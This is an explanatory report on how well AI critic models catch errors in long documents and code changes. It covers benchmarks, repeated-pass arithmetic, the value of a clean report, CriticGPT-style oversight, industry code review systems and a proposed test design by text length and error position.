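The collection has 100 planted contradictions, and the first stage kept 92 of them. GPT-5.1 then read each pair of clauses with the surrounding text and confirmed 76 contradictions, with five false alarms. When it saw only the two clauses, it confirmed 81 but raised 29 false alarms. The precision is somewhat overstated, because the researchers didn't count a report as false if it linked a planted clause to an unrelated real one.

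By comparison, two other models found more than 90% of the contradictions within single policies when they read each policy whole, but fewer than 14% of their reports were correct. The filters therefore made the reports far more usable but did not find more errors. Since the policies averaged only about 18 clauses, this is little evidence about long documents. The filters do make it possible to find contradictions between policies, which models cannot find by reading one policy at a time. However, the models confirmed only 55% to 59% of these contradictions, compared with 82% to 94% of those within a policy.

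### Writing down the claims first

Another way to avoid millions of comparisons is to take notes. The critic goes through the text once and records each claim in a fixed form, such as the subject, the property, the value and the page. It then compares only claims about the same subject. Suppose a report contains 2,000 claims about 200 subjects, ten for each. Comparing every pair would take almost two million comparisons, but comparing only the pairs within each subject takes 9,000, and a simple program can do many of them.

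In the maintenance report with the leaking pump, the notes would put the two dates next to the claim of eleven days, and a program could subtract the dates to check it. However, a claim left out of the notes can't be recovered later, and the critic may file the same thing under two subjects if it appears under two names.

*LongHarness Bench* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) compared this with several alternatives. Models were given packets of 700 memos containing 2,500 statements. Exactly 15 memos in each packet contradicted the rest, but only when several memos were read together. For example, one memo names the teacher of a course, another gives that teacher's time slot, and a third puts the teacher of the course in a different slot. The model had to name exactly those 15 memos. The table shows how GPT-5.6 Sol did with different tools and ways of working.

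| Way of working | Packets fully solved | Cost per packet |
|---|---|---|
| Read all the memos at once | 44% | $1.17 |
| Put the facts in a table and check them with a script | 100% | $0.58 |
| Send pieces to further model calls and combine the results | 92% | $7.23 |
| Reread the memos or have separate calls check overlapping groups | 10% | $3.11 |
| Search for memos with related meanings | 6% | $2.77 |

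The table of facts worked best and required the least reading. The model read each memo once, and the script could then check every combination.

Missing one memo out of 15 fails the whole packet, so these scores may exaggerate the differences in recall. If the model found each memo independently and made no false reports, solving 44% of packets would require a recall of about 95%, and solving 6% would require about 83%. Real failures may not fit these assumptions, and some systems in the benchmark ran out of budget before reaching an answer.

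The memos also suit the method unusually well because they describe definite relationships that fit in a table. A claim such as "management remains cautious about expansion" would be harder to record and compare. The method also works only with a capable enough model. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.3 solved no packets by reading directly, but with the same tools they solved 64% and 58%. Kimi-K2.6 solved none either way. On another task, finding everyone who met a set of conditions, the same tools lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 58% to 42%.

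### Searching and dividing the work

An agent with search tools can notice a claim, search for passages about the same subject and compare them without reading everything. But it must either already suspect the claim or search for every claim in the text. In the memo test, a search for one claim often returned related memos but not the two that together disproved it.

Searching by meaning helped GPT-5.6 Sol find pairs of programs that do the same thing in a set of 200, raising its score from 44% to 52%. In this task, the passage the model needed was similar to the one it started from. The same method should help find a contradiction between two similarly worded clauses, but a contradiction that appears only when three memos are read together is much harder to find this way.

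Searching for more text can make results worse even when a system already has the right pair of passages. In *CLASH*, the best agent with search tools had an F1 of 69% on the workplace policies, compared with 84% for a single reading with five clauses on each side. One explanation is that the agent used unrelated information from the extra text to explain the conflict away. Specialist agents and agents that debated each pair also did no better than 69%. The most competitive alternative, at 83.7%, rechecked a pair only when the first verdict was uncertain.

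In Pham and colleagues' tests, dividing the reading among several model calls solved 92% of the memo packets but cost about 12 times as much as the table of facts. On the program pairs, it scored 2% at $7.86 per attempt, while reading everything at once scored 44% at $0.78. Dividing the work is worthwhile only if it makes the last step smaller, but here the separate calls sorted the programs into broad families with similar purposes, which left the main model with too many candidates to compare.

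### Repeating the check

The simplest remedy is to run the same critic several times and combine the reports. If it has a chance p of finding an error in one pass, and the passes are independent, its chance of finding the error at least once in k passes is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If each pass has an independent probability p = 0.4 of finding an error, then k = 3 passes would find it with probability 1 − 0.6³, or about 78%. This would nearly double the recall but take three times the compute.

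The real gain is smaller because the passes aren't independent, as the same model tends to miss the same errors each time. Suppose it finds half of the errors 70% of the time and the other half 10% of the time. Its average recall in one pass is still 40%, but after three passes it is 62% instead of 78%. In the worst case, it finds the same 40% of the errors on every pass, so extra passes don't help.

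In *SWR-Bench* (2025), a test of code review, Gemini 2.5 Flash reviewed the same code changes ten times, and another call to the same model merged the ten reports. Recall rose by 119%, to 30.4%, so a single pass found about 14% of the known problems. If each pass had an independent 14% chance of finding each problem, ten passes would have found 78% of them. The merging step may have dropped some correct reports, but the result also fits a reviewer that finds about 30% of the problems, each in nearly half of its passes, and never finds the rest.

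Combining reports also combines their false alarms. The published F1 rose from about 15% to 21.9%, which implies that precision stayed at around 17%. Because recall more than doubled at about the same precision, the number of false reports also more than doubled. A user could keep only the errors that at least two of three passes report, but with p = 0.4 that would find 35% of errors, compared with 40% for a single pass. Such voting removes false alarms, but it recovers missed errors only if the critic already finds them more than half the time.

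Multiple passes are more useful if they miss different errors. *SWR-Bench* also combined reports from different models, which may be less likely to miss the same errors. Changing the order of the text between passes might help too, because a critic that tends to miss errors near the end will otherwise do so on every pass. Suppose a critic finds 60% of errors in the first half and 20% of those in the second. Two independent passes in the same order would find 84% of the early errors and 36% of the late ones, or 60% on average. If the halves were swapped for the second pass, the two passes together would find 68% of the errors in each half.

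Reordering works only when the parts make sense in any order, as separate memos or the functions in a file often do. Reordering the chapters of a book would create contradictions that aren't in the original. Reordering could also make the critic miss errors it would otherwise have found, as happened when Haroon and colleagues shuffled Java programs. This is a reason to keep the original pass and run the reordered one as well.

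A second pass can also have the system reflect on its own first review. In *CR-Bench-v2* (2026), a code review test with 584 cases, adding this step helped every model tested detect a larger share of the known defects and write more useful comments, although the best systems still caught only about a third of the defects. The usefulness of the comments was a poor guide to how much a reviewer had missed. Comments from Google's Gemini Code Assist were useful 78% of the time, but it detected only 8.1% of the defects.

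## What the losses mean for AI critics

Programmers who act on Gemini Code Assist's comments will fix real problems. But the tool misses most defects, so merging a change because the tool made no comments is a large risk. Plans for supervising AI with critics depend on people using what the critics find, but people who are short of time may also come to treat a report without findings as approval. This is riskier for longer texts.

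### The critic finds a flaw and a person checks it

Developers train models partly on people's ratings of their answers, which works only while people can tell good answers from bad ones. Scalable oversight methods aim to keep human supervision working beyond that point. With an AI critic, a person can check the flaws it reports instead of having to find them. For example, finding two figures that disagree on pages 12 and 250 of a report could take days, but checking them takes a minute once the critic has pointed them out.

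In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) tested this with CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family that OpenAI trained to criticize code written by ChatGPT. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into the code, described each one, and checked that an existing critic missed it in at least one of three attempts. Contractors then compared critiques without knowing whether a person or a model had written them.

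CriticGPT caught many more of the inserted bugs than human contractors did, although the contractors took a median of about 50 minutes per example. On code with naturally occurring bugs, raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time. McAleese and colleagues think the contractors did worse mainly because they wrote shorter reviews, so human critics, like models, can report too little.

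Some contractors started from CriticGPT's comments. They often deleted comments but less often added new ones. These teams of contractor and critic reported fewer invented bugs than the critic alone and caught about as many real ones. The contractors therefore corrected many of the critic's false alarms but did little to make up for its misses. If that also happens with long documents, a team that starts from the comments of a critic with low recall will have low recall too.

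The code was very short. The answers in the training data averaged less than 400 tokens, or about a page, and 95% had fewer than about 660. McAleese and colleagues say that the test snippets were also typically short and that the critic couldn't work across several files. A document of 100,000 tokens is about 250 times as long as the average answer, so the experiment provides good evidence for the method but almost none about how well it works on long inputs.

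CriticGPT's comments also made no significant difference when contractors had 20 minutes to decide which of two solutions to a hard competition programming problem was correct. The researchers suspect this was because they had sampled many solutions to find ones that were hard to judge, but only one critique of each.

### A dataset of known flaws

FindTheFlaws, by Recchia and colleagues, records what is wrong with each flawed answer, so experimenters can tell when a critic persuades someone by pointing to a flaw that isn't there. Its five parts cover medicine, mathematics, science, programming and a mixed set of questions on law, surgery and the invented language Lojban. A model that does poorly on one part can serve as the judge, with a stronger model as the critic.

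For the science questions, experts revised most of the flawed solutions to make the errors subtle and try to fool a non-expert who could search the internet. This is close to the situation that worries researchers, in which a capable model produces convincing work that its supervisor can't easily check.

The 452 arguments in the mixed set average only about 11 sentences, although Recchia and colleagues call the solutions "long-form". Experimenters can use the dataset to test whether a critic identifies the real flaw in a difficult argument, but to test the effect of length, they would have to place such arguments in much longer texts.

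The dataset also shows that checking a finding isn't always quick or certain. For 20% of the sentences in the surgery arguments, two reviewers disagreed about whether there was a problem. On a set of medical questions chosen to be hard for GPT-4, clinicians spent a median of 29 minutes per question, and for 97 of the 319 questions, neither of two clinicians gave the official answer.

### What a clean report is worth

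Suppose a critic reports no flaws in a text. The chance that the text is flawed anyway depends on three quantities: the share of texts that are flawed (p), the share of flawed texts that the critic flags (r), and the share of sound texts that it wrongly flags (f). The formula is

chance of a flaw after a clean report = p(1 − r) / (p(1 − r) + (1 − p)(1 − f))

Suppose 100 out of 200 texts are flawed and a critic flags 5% of the sound ones. The other 95 sound texts get a clean report. At 80% recall, 20 flawed texts also get a clean report, so the chance that a text with a clean report is flawed is 20 out of 115, or 17%. At 30% recall, 70 flawed texts get a clean report, and the chance is 70 out of 165, or 42%, which is only 8 percentage points lower than before the check.

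The table gives the result for other starting points. All of these numbers are illustrative, and the false positive rate is 5% throughout.

| Share of texts that are flawed | Chance of a flaw after a clean report, 80% recall | Chance of a flaw after a clean report, 30% recall |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.2% | 0.7% |
| 10% | 2% | 8% |
| 50% | 17% | 42% |
| 90% | 65% | 87% |

When a critic finds no errors, that result can be less reliable for a longer text, because length can lower recall and also makes an error more likely. If each page independently has a 2% chance of containing an error, about 10% of 5-page texts have at least one, compared with 90% of 114-page texts. If a critic has 80% recall on the short texts and 30% on the long ones, the chance that a text contains an error after the critic finds none is 2% for a short text and 86% for a long one.

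This may be too pessimistic for texts with several errors, because the critic needs to find only one to flag the text. If it finds each error 30% of the time, independently, it will flag 76% of texts with four errors. But the user then gets a report with one or two findings and may assume the rest of the text is fine.

Results from *SWR-Bench* suggest that this assumption would often be wrong. A code review tool using Gemini 2.5 Pro found 38% of the known issues in changes with one issue, 24% in those with two, 16% in those with three and 9% in those with five or more. In changes with several issues, it found about half an issue per change on average, however many there were. Only 22 changes had five or more issues, but the pattern is what one would expect from a reviewer that writes a short report whatever it is reviewing.

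### Why low recall can still be useful

Low recall reduces the value of a flag much less than the value of a clean report. In the example where half of all texts are flawed, a flag is right 94% of the time at 80% recall and 86% of the time at 30% recall. GPT-5 found 136 real inconsistencies in published papers, which was useful even though it missed about half of the inconsistencies that authors later fixed.

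Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, give a formula for deciding whether a code reviewer should report a possible bug:

value = P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose catching a bug saves 120 minutes, checking a finding takes 10 minutes, and a false alarm does another 15 minutes' worth of harm through distraction and lost trust. The finding is worth reporting if it has at least a 19% chance of being right. If checking took an hour, it would need a 56% chance. A critic can therefore raise many false alarms and still be useful if each finding quotes the two conflicting passages, but not if the reader has to work through 50 pages to check it.

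CriticGPT helped in this way with answers from ChatGPT's training data that a first rater had called flawless. When CriticGPT reported a problem, people who reviewed the answer with the critique found a serious problem 24% of the time. Without critiques, second raters gave similarly low ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers. Part of the gap exists because CriticGPT selected suspicious answers for review, but that selection is useful to someone who can't reread everything.

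The formula puts a value on reports but leaves out the harm done when a reader takes the absence of reports as approval. Trębacz and colleagues warn against treating a clean review as "a guarantee of safety". They deliberately gave up some recall because programmers stop using a reviewer that raises too many false alarms. This is a sensible choice for a tool that assists people, but it makes a clean review less informative.

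### Code review at work

Several companies now run critics on a very large scale. Anthropic's March 2026 announcement, *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*, is one of the few sources that give results by size of code change. The system uses a team of agents to look for bugs in each proposed change and then check the findings. It reports issues in 84% of changes of more than 1,000 lines, averaging 7.5 issues, and in 31% of changes of fewer than 50 lines, averaging 0.5.

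Those figures imply more than 10 issues per 1,000 lines in the small changes and fewer than 7.5 in the large ones, even though the system assigns more agents to large changes. The system may miss a larger share of the issues in large changes. But large changes may also have fewer bugs per line, for example because they include a lot of renamed or automatically generated code. Anthropic does not report recall, so there is no way to tell which explanation is right.

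Engineers marked less than 1% of the findings as incorrect, although some may have ignored incorrect findings without marking them. The share of changes that received substantive comments rose from 16% to 54%. Anthropic leaves the decision to approve a change to people.

OpenAI's reviewer handled more than 100,000 external changes a day by October 2025. It commented on 36% of the changes that OpenAI's coding agent Codex had written entirely on its own. To measure recall, Trębacz and colleagues used problems that an earlier reviewer had found and people had confirmed. The reviewer found more of these in human-written code than in code by Codex, which uses the same underlying model as the reviewer. This test can't count bugs that both the earlier reviewer and the people missed.

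Meta goes further and lets a clean AI review count toward approval. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes RADAR, which has reviewed more than 535,000 changes and put more than 331,000 of them into use. Changes that RADAR reviewed had a third of the revert rate and a fiftieth of the production incident rate of other changes. These results are the best argument against a rule that an AI critic finding no errors must never count as approval.

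However, RADAR accepts only changes that other checks have found to be low-risk. Its language model must be at least 8 out of 10 confident, and it rejects changes that are complex or substantially alter the code's structure. A separate risk score also limits which changes qualify. Adams and colleagues say such a score might flag 10% of changes and catch 60% of those that cause incidents. Before the critic read any code, the remaining 90% would then already cause incidents at about one-thirteenth the rate of the flagged changes.

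The clean-report table shows why this can work. If only 1% of the selected changes are flawed, the risk after a clean report is below 1% even at 30% recall. The risk is low mostly because of the selection, and the critic lowers it a little further. Using the critic alone on large, complicated changes would not give the same result.

Pressure to rely on clean reports is growing. At Meta, significant lines per change that people put into use rose 106% in a year, while the share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell. Kerner (2026), in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*, reports that 47% of 377 surveyed engineers and engineering leaders said their organizations rely on AI agents to review code those agents wrote. CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey.

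Adding an AI reviewer may not relieve that pressure. Murphy-Hill (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, surveyed 2,590 people at a large software company and found no link between using AI review and less difficulty keeping up with the volume of changes. The result doesn't show that AI review saves no time, because teams with the heaviest workloads may be more likely to use it.

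### How an average hides the losses

A critic's overall score depends on how the errors in the test are divided between short and long texts. Suppose a test has 90 short texts and 10 long ones, with one error in each, and the critic finds 80% of the errors in the short texts and 30% in the long ones. Its overall recall is 75%. If a company has the same mix of documents, but with 9 errors in the short ones and 40 in the long ones, a critic that finds errors at the same rates would catch about 19 of the 49, or 39%.

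Kumar, Bararia and Raj (2026), in *Bigger Isn't Always Better*, report an extreme case. Claude Haiku 4.5's F1 was 0.365 across 150 code changes, but 0.657 on the 92 changes with fewer than 10 lines and 0.043 on the 14 with more than 150 lines. Anyone who used the overall score to choose a reviewer for large changes would expect a score more than eight times the actual one.

The size of the changes probably isn't the main reason for the gap. Every change with more than 50 lines was real, while most of the small changes had simple planted bugs. The real changes were also bug fixes, and the scoring treated the code that each fix removed or altered as the bug. If the models saw the fix as the proposed change, they had to flag code it was already correcting to get credit. The calculations are also in doubt, because combining two models' findings supposedly lowered recall, which can't happen if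 the combination keeps everything either model found.

### How people compare

People also miss more errors in some places than in others. Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (*First Come First Served*, 2022) asked 106 participants, mostly software developers, to review a code change with five files of 44 to 63 lines each. The first and last files each contained a bug, and the researchers swapped these two files for about half of the participants.

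One bug was a condition that left out a case described in the documentation. When its file came first, 34 of 56 participants found it (61%), compared with 18 of 50 when it came last (36%). The other bug was a missing "break" statement, which makes a program run on into the next case. 52% of participants found it when its file came first and 43% when it came last, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

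Participants had the first file on screen for an average of 8.6 minutes and the last for 6.1, yet more than 70% thought that position had not affected whether they found the bugs. The experiment was better controlled than most tests on models, because only the order of the files varied, but it was small, with two bugs and about 250 lines of code.

Larger studies of real code reviews fit the result but can't establish the cause. Fregnan and colleagues also found that later files received fewer comments across 219,476 proposed changes. In *Does Order Matter?*, Rahman, Codabux and Roy (2026) examined 330,343 changes and found that the odds of any given file getting a comment fell by about 8.7% with each additional file in the change, which amounts to about 60% for ten more files.

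Rahman and colleagues also found that 56.7% of files in first position were later involved in a bug fix, compared with 61.5% of those in thirtieth. The difference is small, and the measure is very loose because it counts more than half of all files as faulty. File order is normally alphabetical, so early and late files may also differ in what they do.

If people and critics both do worse near the end of the input, adding a person won't close the gap between early and late errors. Suppose a person finds 61% of early errors and 36% of late ones, as with the first of Fregnan's bugs, and a critic finds 60% and 20%. If their misses are independent, together they will find 84% of the early errors but only 49% of the late ones. If the person reads the files in reverse order and their two rates swap, together they will find 74% of the early errors and 69% of the late ones.

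No published experiment seems to have had people and current models search the same long texts for the same planted errors. CriticGPT beat contractors on about a page of code, and the finance students who outscored GPT-4o in precision read mostly short documents. Kumar's code review test doesn't allow a fair comparison either, because it used human comments as the answer key, so people would score 100% whatever they had missed. It is therefore unknown whether a careful person still does better than the best AI critics on a 300-page document.

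### A test by length and position

An organization can run a controlled test to see how a critic performs on the organization's own long documents. The design below uses errors that a reader can recognize from one passage. The exact numbers are suggestions.

1. **Plant the errors.** Choose 100 errors and four text lengths: 2,000, 8,000, 32,000 and 128,000 tokens. Put each error 10%, 50% and 90% of the way through a text of each length. This gives 12 cells with the same 100 errors in each. The surrounding text should come from the kind of document the critic will check.
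2. **Make error-free controls.** For each of the 1,200 flawed texts, make a copy with a correct version of the same passage, equally long and in the same place. The critic then can't use an interruption or a change in length as a clue.
3. **Check the controls.** Have experts examine what the critic reports in them, and correct any natural errors in both copies. *SWR-Bench* took similar care with its 500 clean code changes, which it matched in size to the flawed ones. Its creators dropped changes that later bug fixes had shown to be faulty, and two people checked each of the rest.
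4. **Fix the false positive rate.** Ask the critic to score its confidence in each finding from 0 to 100. For each length, use half of the controls to find the cutoff at which it reports something in 5% of them, and confirm the rate on the other half. Apply that cutoff to the flawed texts.
5. **Report every cell.** Count an error as found only if the critic identifies the planted flaw. Publish all 12 recall figures, along with the false positive rate at each length.

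With 100 errors in a cell, a recall of 50% has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. The test has 2,400 texts and about 102 million tokens. Reading them all once would cost about $300 at an illustrative $3 per million tokens, and preparing them would cost far more.

The design also helps separate the effects of absolute and relative position. An error 10% of the way through a 32,000-token text comes after 3,200 tokens, and one halfway through an 8,000-token text comes after 4,000. If recall is about the same for these two errors but differs between the 10% and 50% positions within each text, absolute position probably matters more than relative position.

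The experimenters should also report results with one cutoff for all lengths, because most users will run the critic that way. If recall falls only with the single cutoff, the critic flags errors less readily in long texts. If recall also falls when each length has its own cutoff, the critic is worse at telling flawed texts from sound ones when they are long.

The test should cover the whole system that people will use, including any chunking. Contradictions need their own set of texts, with the distance between the two conflicting passages as a third variable. Agent records also need their own set, where critics have trouble picking out the decisive mistake among many. A set with ten errors per text would show whether the critic stops after a few findings.

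The organization can then put the recall figures into the clean-report formula, along with its own estimate of how many texts of each length are flawed. It can also use the figures to decide which pages people should review. If a critic finds 75% of errors near the start of a 128,000-token document but only 30% of those near the end, a person with time to read 50 pages should read the last 50.
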